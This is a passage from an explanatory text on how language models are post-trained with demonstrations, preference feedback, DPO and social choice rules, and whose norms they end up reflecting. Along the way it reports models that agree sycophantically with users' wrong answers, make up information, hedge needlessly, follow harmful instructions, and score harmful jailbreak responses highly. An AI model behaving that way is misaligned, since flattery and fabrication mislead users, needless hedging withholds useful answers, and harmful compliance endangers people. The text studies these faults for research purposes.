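In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how strong an intervention it takes to shift each of a model's values. They gave models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten broad values. Their interventions, from weakest to strongest, were a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, training with SFT or DPO, and continued pretraining on selected documents. In principle, they assigned each value to the weakest intervention that shifted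 its score by more than a cutoff. If none did, they called the value "pre-train locked".

They tested two small models, which gave 20 cases. A prompt was enough in most of them, and only one received the "locked" label: tradition in Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares it with three other values in the same model:

| Value | Shift from prompt | Shift from reasoning | Shift from SFT | Shift from DPO | Assigned intervention |
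|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | Continued pretraining |
| Conformity | 0.275 | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.134 | Prompt |
| Universalism | 0.296 | 0.126 | 0.264 | 0.071 | Prompt |
| Power | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 0.335 | Training |

The evidence does not support the label. Zhang and colleagues assigned it by default, because interventions that needed less compute than continued pretraining had fallen short, and they report no result from continued pretraining. The model had also already been post-trained, which could have caused the resistance.

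The label also depends on a cutoff whose value they don't give. They based it on differences between national populations, but their assignments imply two different values. In the main results, a shift of 0.240 was too small and one of 0.263 was enough. In a second test on other data, 0.215 was enough. SFT shifted tradition by 0.227, so tradition would be locked under the first cutoff but not under the second. The second test left out SFT, so it could not have corrected the label.

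Tradition was also not always the hardest value to shift, since SFT moved conformity less and DPO moved universalism less. Power counts as needing training because training moved it much further than a prompt did, but Zhang and colleagues also describe a prompt that raised its score from 0.44 to 0.85. The measure also ignores direction, so a shift away from the intended value counts as much as a shift toward it.

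The second test was meant to check whether the assignments held on new data, and they did in 14 of 20 cases. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so predicting "prompt" every time would have been more accurate. The DPO figures are identical in both sets of results, so they add no independent evidence.

Prompts shifted Tradition only weakly in both models, so it can fairly be described as hard to shift with these prompts. It matters more for reliability that a prompt could shift most of the other scores by about as much as national populations differ, even though both models had already been through post-training. Users can write such prompts as easily as developers can.

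## When does feedback work better than examples?

Supervised fine-tuning makes a demonstrated response more likely, but unlike a preference comparison, a demonstration contains no information about which alternative is worst. In the worked example of the antibiotics user, RLHF with β = 1 raised corrections to 53%, with hedging at 29% and agreement at 18%. Suppose fine-tuning on demonstrated corrections also raised corrections to 53%, but reduced agreement and hedging proportionally from their initial 50% and 30%. The fine-tuned model would correct the user as often as the RLHF model, but it would agree with the false claim 29% of the time instead of 18%.

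Demonstrations also tie a model's quality to what people can write. If contractors of mixed ability write the answers, a model that imitates them perfectly is about as good as the average contractor. Comparisons can push the model toward the best answers it produces. Liu and colleagues add that it is hard to specify a single correct response to imitate for norms such as politeness and harmlessness. DITTO's results with fewer than ten demonstrations suggest that comparisons can help even when a method has to construct them from those demonstrations.

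### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test of this argument on summaries. They fine-tuned models to imitate the short summaries that writers had added to about 120,000 of their own Reddit posts. Contractors then made about 64,000 comparisons between summaries, using a list of quality criteria. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the policy on it with PPO.

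In 61% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the Reddit users' own. For a supervised model about ten times as large, the figure was 43%. The supervised model was trained to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, so people could hardly have preferred its summaries much more than 50% of the time. The Reddit users' summaries also varied in quality, which left plenty of room for improvement.

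The feedback-trained models wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written references, without any training on news. People also preferred summaries from models optimised for the learned reward to those from models optimised for ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference. Reinforcement learning therefore needed a reward based on human choices to produce the better summaries.

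### What feedback added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. Their 40 or so contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. During reinforcement learning, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts, which had no labels. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not in the training set.

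Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had these results against other models of its own size:

| Opponent | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% |

Two researchers each spent an hour looking for their two best prompts, and the reward model was used to select the few-shot prompt from these four. Overall, the supervised model ranked between prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The second and third figures do not contradict this ranking, because their margins of error overlap.

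The small-model result compares a trained assistant with a base model, so it mostly measures the value of post-training in general. The 73% result is more relevant here. However, the feedback-trained model started from supervised fine-tuning, then received rankings and extra prompts, and its training took about 12 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. The comparison measures what feedback adds to demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much the model would have improved if Ouyang and colleagues had spent the same money on more demonstrations.

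More demonstrations would not have helped if they covered the wrong kinds of task. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. These models won 30% and 27% of comparisons with the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

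Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The model had therefore learned more than its trainers' preferences, though both groups of raters came from the same contracting firms.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Results for particular norms are more mixed. On *TruthfulQA*, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

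InstructGPT still sometimes accepted false premises, the same fault as in the antibiotics example. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. Ouyang and colleagues think the training data contained too few prompts of this kind. InstructGPT also sometimes hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers trace this fault to their instructions, which told raters to reward humility.

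When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Feedback had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The supervised model was the least toxic of the three, but raters liked its outputs least in this test, perhaps because some were very short or degenerate.

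Bias did not decrease on either of two stereotype tests, and instructing the model to be respectful increased the measured bias. This increase is hard to interpret because any strong preference between paired sentences counts as bias, and the instructed model seemed more certain of its choices in general.

Later research found the same unevenness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general-purpose preference data. Training did not reliably improve results on these measures and often made them worse. *Aligning to What?* applied three preference-based methods, including DPO, to Llama 3 8B and measured overt and covert bias against African Americans. In most cases, bias stayed about the same or increased, probably because comparisons about general quality seldom depend on whether a response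 contains a stereotype, so the reward contains little information about stereotyping.

### New inputs and less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested how well each method works on inputs unlike its training data. They used 7-billion-parameter LLaMa models. For summaries, they trained the models on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For instructions, they took models that other researchers had trained and tested them on three sets of prompts: new prompts similar to the training data, a mixture from other datasets, and "sequential" prompts whose steps build on each other. GPT-4 judged whether each response was better than a reference response.

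RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. To see whether it also lost less on unfamiliar inputs, Kirk and colleagues calculated a generalisation gap:

gap = win rate on familiar inputs − win rate on unfamiliar inputs

The two models had similar gaps on news articles and on the mixed prompts. RLHF's gap was clearly smaller only on the sequential instructions. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher on the mixed prompts than on the familiar ones. The claim that RLHF generalises better is therefore well supported only for the largest change in inputs, though Kirk and colleagues point out that chatbot users often produce changes that large.

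Much of the benefit of feedback may come from the reward model, however a developer uses it. Using it to pick the best of 16 samples from the supervised model worked better than RLHF for summaries but worse for instructions. The reward model also matched human choices almost as often on news (71.6% of comparisons) as on Reddit (75.8%).

However, when Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs, RLHF's summaries varied much less than SFT's in wording and meaning. There was no clear difference in whether the summaries contradicted one another. Even summaries of different posts were slightly more alike with RLHF. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

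The training is meant to remove some variety, such as replies that agree with a user's false beliefs. But a model that gives every user the same correction has also lost useful alternatives, and it leaves best-of-n and GRPO with fewer distinct replies to compare.

When Kirk and colleagues increased β, performance fell as they expected, but variety also fell, although a larger β might be expected to preserve it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning is often not the main cause of lost variety. One line of models lost most of its variety during SFT, and another during DPO. A model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning typically kept 94% of the base model's variety. The loss still depends on the reward and the task, and one model lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning on grade-school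 maths problems.

### Safety with and without comparisons

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared six methods on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMa. Two of them are variants of DPO. KTO learns from responses marked good or bad, without needing pairs, and ORPO adds a comparison between responses to ordinary SFT on the preferred one. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, first for requests like those in the safety training data and then for two unfamiliar datasets:

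| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

Each model wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests, so none got these results by refusing everything. An AI judge made the assessments, and its safety verdicts matched human verdicts 98.4% of the time.

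The SFT row is not a fair test of demonstrations because Janiak and colleagues trained that model only on general instructions, while the other methods also had about 10,800 safety examples. Best-of-16 used a reward model trained on those examples, but it could only choose among the SFT model's responses, nearly all of which were harmful on DataAdvisor. It is fairer to compare the four methods that trained the policy on the same data. Of these, ORPO, the only one that includes SFT, did worst on unfamiliar requests. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT component is the cause, although the methods also differed in other settings.

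Studies that train models on safety demonstrations find that the results depend heavily on the dataset. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that one set of demonstrations made reasoning models safer, while two others had little effect or made them less safe. The gains also varied between model families and often came with worse reasoning. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), plain GRPO outperformed SFT methods designed for safety. The choice of examples still affected the outcome, though, because models that had first learned through SFT to check the safety of their own answers ended up safer after GRPO than those with other starting points.

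### Learning from the model's own answers

SFT and RLHF differ both in their training signal and in whose text the model learns from. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, so training covers the mistakes it currently makes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by giving both methods the same target.

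They paired multiple-choice questions with copies in which a user insists on a wrong answer. The target was the behaviour of the original model when it saw no such opinion. For SFT, the original model answered the clean questions in advance, and the trained model learned to give those answers to the biased copies. For on-policy training, the model answered each biased question itself, and the original model, seeing the clean version, assessed every token. Training reduced the average of

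log π(token | biased question) − log π₀(token | clean question)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and both also see the answer so far. If a token is likely only because of the user's opinion, this difference is large and training makes the token less likely.

Across three models, the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and to 8.1% with on-policy training. SFT also damaged other abilities more, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test in one case. Neither method used human feedback or a learned reward, so part of the advantage usually credited to feedback may come from training the model on its own answers.

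### When a comparison teaches the wrong difference

DPO learns from whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, including differences that nobody meant to reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had a user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

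The comparisons looked harmless. Of roughly 260,000, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded false agreement. But for about half the data, the developers had used a shortcut instead of judging responses: a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. If one model C writes all the preferred responses and another model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

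log( p_C(response) / p_R(response) )

This reward is high for anything more typical of the large model, including its tendency to give in. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on this shortcut data alone, the rate reached 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's responses counted as preferred, cut it to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred responses from the full dataset raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Examples were safer here because the model learned less of the difference between the two models that wrote the responses. Comparisons that GPT-4.1 chose from a wide pool of models also did less harm than the shortcut data.

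### When the model rarely gives the wanted answer

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, so methods that train on prewritten answers have an advantage when the desired behaviour is rare. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained one model in nine ways and tested whether it followed a supplied text that contradicted its memory. DPO helped most and SFT helped moderately. GRPO hardly helped, because the starting model seldom gave the answer in the text. The GRPO training itself worked, since it raised the score of the smaller of two models on a standard question-answering test from 0.44 to 0.56.

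DPO can fail on rare behaviour too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training figures were near-perfect, but the model refused none of 16 test requests. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply.

The DPO loss shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, while compliance remains almost certain. The refusal's log ratio is log 1,000, or 6.9, and the compliant response's is about 0. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.001, although the model still complies 999 times in 1,000. SFT avoids this problem because its loss depends on the probability of the refusal itself, and would still be 6.9. The developers of Manacá turned to SFT for their next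 round of safety training.

### When examples do as well

Several earlier comparisons found that SFT memorises its training prompts while reinforcement learning generalises and stays closer to the base model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes this, finding that ordinary SFT with suitable data generalised as well as reinforcement learning or better. It also notes that reinforcement learning often stalls on hard tasks unless the model has first learned from strong demonstrations.

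*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models on the same questions with SFT and with two versions of GRPO. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 95.1% on one set of maths problems against at most 86.6% for GRPO. Of the two tests closest to honesty, GRPO did better on TruthfulQA (97.3% and 99.1%, against 95.6% for SFT), and SFT did better on HaluEval, which concerns made-up information (72.8%, against 67.5% and 70.9% for GRPO). The training questions tested reasoning, so any effect on honesty was a by-product. According to the paper, the result should not be treated as a general ranking, because the methods did not have equal computation and a different reward could change the outcome.

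*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. It proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that SFT generalises to new problems if the training answers give enough weight to the methods those problems require. Reinforcement learning explores and ends up with a more balanced spread of answers, so it depends less on which methods the demonstrators favoured. For honesty, the relevant methods might include correcting a false belief and admitting ignorance. If the demonstrations contain only corrections, adding more of them will not teach the model to admit ignorance. Reinforcement learning could teach this, but only if the model already admits ignorance sometimes and the reward favours doing so when it is appropriate.

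## Whose norms does the model end up with?

Feedback training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output its raters preferred. The result depends on who the raters were, what instructions they followed and how the developer handled disagreements among them. Ouyang and colleagues described these choices for InstructGPT in unusual detail.

OpenAI's researchers selected raters partly for agreement with their own judgments. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Someone whose idea of a good answer differed from OpenAI's was therefore less likely to be hired, and those who were hired could pick up the company's view. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under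 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, reports that its raters were more likely to be White and American.

The model's norms also depended on the prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. For much of the project, these customers had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. A customer who wants to keep people on a website for as long as possible may want different answers than the site's users do. Only about 1% of the prompts used for the reward model, probably a few hundred, asked for a moral judgement, so there was little direct evidence of anyone's views on moral questions.

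To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one rater judge each comparison. Where raters would have disagreed, the label depended on who got the task, and nothing in the data shows this.

### When 60% of raters prefer one answer

Suppose a user asks whether doctors should always tell dying patients the truth. Answer A says yes, and answer B says the family should decide. If 60% of raters prefer A, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of

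ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

In the exponential solution, training then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A:

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% | A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% | 37% |

Suppose raters split 60/40 between two answers, and the starting model gives each answer equally often. With β = 0.1, the trained model almost always gives the majority's answer, A. The reward model's scores reproduce the 60/40 split exactly, but the split is lost when the policy maximises those scores. The result also depends on the starting model: if it gives A only 1% of the time, the minority's answer remains more common even after training.

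Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the output matches the raters' split when β is 1 and the starting model gives both responses even odds. Even odds are rare in practice. For pairs of responses sampled from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one response nearly all of the probability, perhaps because the two differed in length.

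Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that training maximises the average of r(x,y) − log π(y|x). The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, which produces the 60/40 split in the example. Because this alone can produce meaningless text, they keep the usual penalty for responses to which the starting model gives very low probability. With β = 1, the method reduced their measure of mismatch between model and raters from 2.23 to 1.57. With β = 0.1, the measure fell from 1.53 to 1.33, but the average response nearly doubled in length.

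Matching the split is not always desirable. If 40% of raters believed that antibiotics cure colds, a perfectly matched model would give that answer 40% of the time. Varied answers are easier to justify for the question about dying patients, but each user would still see only one side. A reply that explained both views might serve users better than either A or B.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

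With more than two possible answers, the reward model can also change which one ranks first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when judgements depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

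Suppose raters see three replies to the antibiotics user, which are a blunt correction, a gentle correction and a hedge. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them blunt, gentle, hedge. The other 40%, who dislike bluntness, rank them gentle, hedge, blunt.

| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to hedge | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
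| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Hedge | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

A majority of raters prefers the blunt correction to each of the other replies, but the gentle correction gets the highest reward. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer gentle to blunt, although only 40% do. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained model gives the gentle correction about 95% of the time. If the developer had left out the hedge, which no rater ranks first, the model would give the blunt correction 98% of the time.

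Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model, treating disagreement as noise. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this changes the voting rule to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In this example, the blunt correction wins both of its contests, so taking the majority vote first reverses the result.

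The Borda result is arguably the better one here, because nobody strongly objects to a gentle correction. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think it rewards blandness. It can also work against a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Including the information benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but only 20% of raters vote for it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

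Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison does not record how much the rater cares. They also point out that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. When raters disagree only because of random noise that is similar for every answer, the fitted ranking usually agrees with the average benefit, so the problem is worst on questions where groups of people differ systematically.

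### The case for choosing the rule openly

Social choice theory studies ways of combining many people's judgements into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers already make such decisions, often without noticing, and should use this theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They expect this to lead to fairer systems, fewer overlooked considerations and wider public acceptance.

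One of their examples has 23 voters ranking three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda count and B wins under ranked pairs. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers some other option. More generally, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of ranking three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result, so a developer has to choose which condition to give up.

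Raters may also misreport their views. In the antibiotics example, the 60% who like bluntness could pretend to prefer the hedge to the gentle correction. The gentle correction's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and the hedge's would rise to 0.50, so the blunt correction would come first with 0.60. A campaign group rating a public chatbot might have plenty of reason to do this, though contractors following instructions have little.

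Elections are an imperfect model for learning norms from human feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), drawing on Dai and Fleisig, notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect data. Many of these responses are nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the rewards the standard method assigns, even to unrelated answers. Giving less weight to responses that resemble many others fixes this, but someone then has to define how similar two responses are.

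A real reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen, and this can invalidate a voting rule's theoretical guarantees. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one response but a simple reward model scores the other higher, because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. A good voting rule therefore does not ensure a good result, and no rule can make up for missing the views of people whom the developer never asked.

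### Ways to preserve disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts an average and a spread. A response that divides raters can have the same average as one that leaves them all indifferent, but its spread will be much wider. The developer still has to decide what to do about a wide spread.

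Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores altogether. It looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π's response preferred to π′'s)

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, this method gives the blunt correction every time, because that response beats each alternative. In the 23-voter example, no option beats all the others, so the policy gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

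*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how badly each method can serve the average user. It assumes that people value responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and choose between them with some randomness. A number η sets how reliably they pick the response they value more. With η = 10, someone who values one response 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves.

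When η is large, Nash learning's distortion is at most about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee less. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case distortion is at least about η, and it can grow exponentially with η when the policy must also stay near the starting model. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much users of an actual chatbot lose. Nash learning also doesn't help the students in the Pell Grant example, because with two options and a clear majority, it always gives the majority's choice.

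Other researchers train several reward models, one for each group of raters, or infer an individual user's reward from a few choices. Halpern and colleagues list uses for a set of reward models, including showing users several answers, drafting a consensus statement, or letting users choose. Personalisation avoids the need for a vote, but it may reinforce what each user already thinks. Some researchers therefore want limits on it, which someone would also have to set.

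### Whose views have models reflected?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N answer options, the agreement score is

1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

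| Political group | Base model (davinci) | Model trained with feedback (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model was closest to moderates. The model trained with feedback was closest to liberals and agreed less with every group than the base model did, partly because its answers had become so uniform. For example, it gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden, a level of approval found in no large group of Americans. The 60/40 example shows how feedback could produce such a result, but companies published too little about how their models differed to prove that it did.

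Feedback-trained models also moved toward the views of educated and wealthy people, and all nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. Even generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. Santurkar and colleagues did not treat a perfect match with the US public as a goal. The models they tested all date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current chatbots.

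Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people to judge models' answers directly instead of inferring whose views a model shared. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, with prompts to discuss things that mattered to them or were controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

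Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with responses spread widely around the middle. Participants therefore disagreed about how much their values should count, as well as about the values themselves. The qualities they said they wanted correlated only weakly with those they later credited to their favourite model, so a developer who asks people for principles may get a different norm from one who infers it from their choices. The sample was broader than InstructGPT's, but everyone in it spoke English, and it still leaned White, Western and educated.

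Recruiting more varied raters does not help if they all choose among similar answers. If every candidate answer says that doctors should tell dying patients the truth, no rater can choose an answer that leaves the decision to the family. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models cannot learn certain preferences at all from comparisons collected in standard ways, and introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, meant to capture a wider range of preferences. It does not argue that models should adopt every preference they can represent.

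### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Norms can conflict even when raters agree about each of them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released a large set of comparisons that shows this. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can win by the first standard and lose by the second, and the input to a reward model trained on both parts doesn't indicate which standard the rater used.

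Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each reward model scored one harmful response and one safe one.

| Training data and method | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
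| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. A model trained on the combined data was a compromise, and it still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Learning a distribution of rewards for each response helped only when the researchers used its low end, the value that the reward would exceed 99% of the time. A response then scores well only if it is both reasonably helpful and reasonably harmless. The study tested these reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

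The distributions also showed the conflict without any label for it. In one version of the method, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture of the two.

Using the low end is itself a choice of norm, because it gives whoever objects most something close to a veto. That seems right for instructions that could get someone killed. For the question about dying patients, it would lower the score of any answer that one side strongly disliked, which would push the model toward saying very little.

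### Preferences or norms?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms suited to an assistant's role instead of overall preferences, so they would see a deeper mistake in merging judgements about helpfulness with judgements about harm. The jailbreak results support this, since the merged reward model did worse on each standard than the model trained for that standard. The Pell Grant example also supports it, because an admissions adviser has a duty to mention financial aid to students who may need it, even if many other users find the information dull.

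A defender of preferences can reply that written norms leave things out. Halpern and colleagues point out that much of what raters know is tacit and involves subtle trade-offs. A rater may sense that a correction is condescending even if no written standard of politeness covers it. This is a good reason to keep human judgement, but not a reason to ask people only which response they like better.

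The harder problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that the people who are meant to negotiate the standards may themselves disagree, for example about what a doctor's assistant owes a dying patient, and someone must then decide when the negotiation is over. The role of general-purpose assistant also determines fewer of the standards than the role of admissions adviser, because the same chatbot may act as tutor, comedian and medical reference.

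Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design that combines elements of both approaches. Raters would justify each ranking by saying how well the responses meet principles from a fixed list. The developer would train a separate score for each principle and then learn how to combine the scores, treating each principle as a voter. This keeps the norms separate until the scores are combined and makes their relative weights visible, but someone still has to write the list.

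### Model specs and public input

Developers increasingly write that list themselves and publish it, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic with its constitution. A model spec can settle questions that comparisons leave to chance. For example, developers can state in it that correcting a false belief matters more than pleasing the user, even if most raters prefer the flattering reply. Outsiders can read and criticise the spec and test the model against it, which they can't do with the judgement of 40 contractors.

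A company that publishes its norms still chooses them, much as Solaiman and Dennison chose the US positions behind PALMS. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the researchers who introduced Constitutional AI said they had picked their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is made by combining people's views about principles, and that whoever applies it has discretion when the principles conflict. For example, a spec may require both honesty and compassion but leave open what to tell a dying patient's family, in which case the answer depends on the developer's examples, AI judges and raters.

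In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic researchers and others, members of the public contributed principles to the constitution used to train a model. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a small group is chosen to represent a whole population, or letting people elect representatives. Either method could make a norm more legitimate than one a company chose by itself. PRISM's participants often mentioned factuality, professionalism and harmlessness when they wrote instructions for an ideal model, so people may agree fairly easily on broad principles.

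That agreement still leaves most decisions to the developer, who chooses whom to invite, which questions to ask them, how much support a principle needs and how to turn hundreds of comments into a text. The developer then chooses the training prompts, the weight given to each principle and the value of β, which few members of the public will ever vote on. Any of these training choices can change how often a model tells a dying patient the truth.

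## What happens when a model is trained too hard on a learned reward?

Training a policy to score higher on a learned reward improves its responses up to a point. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

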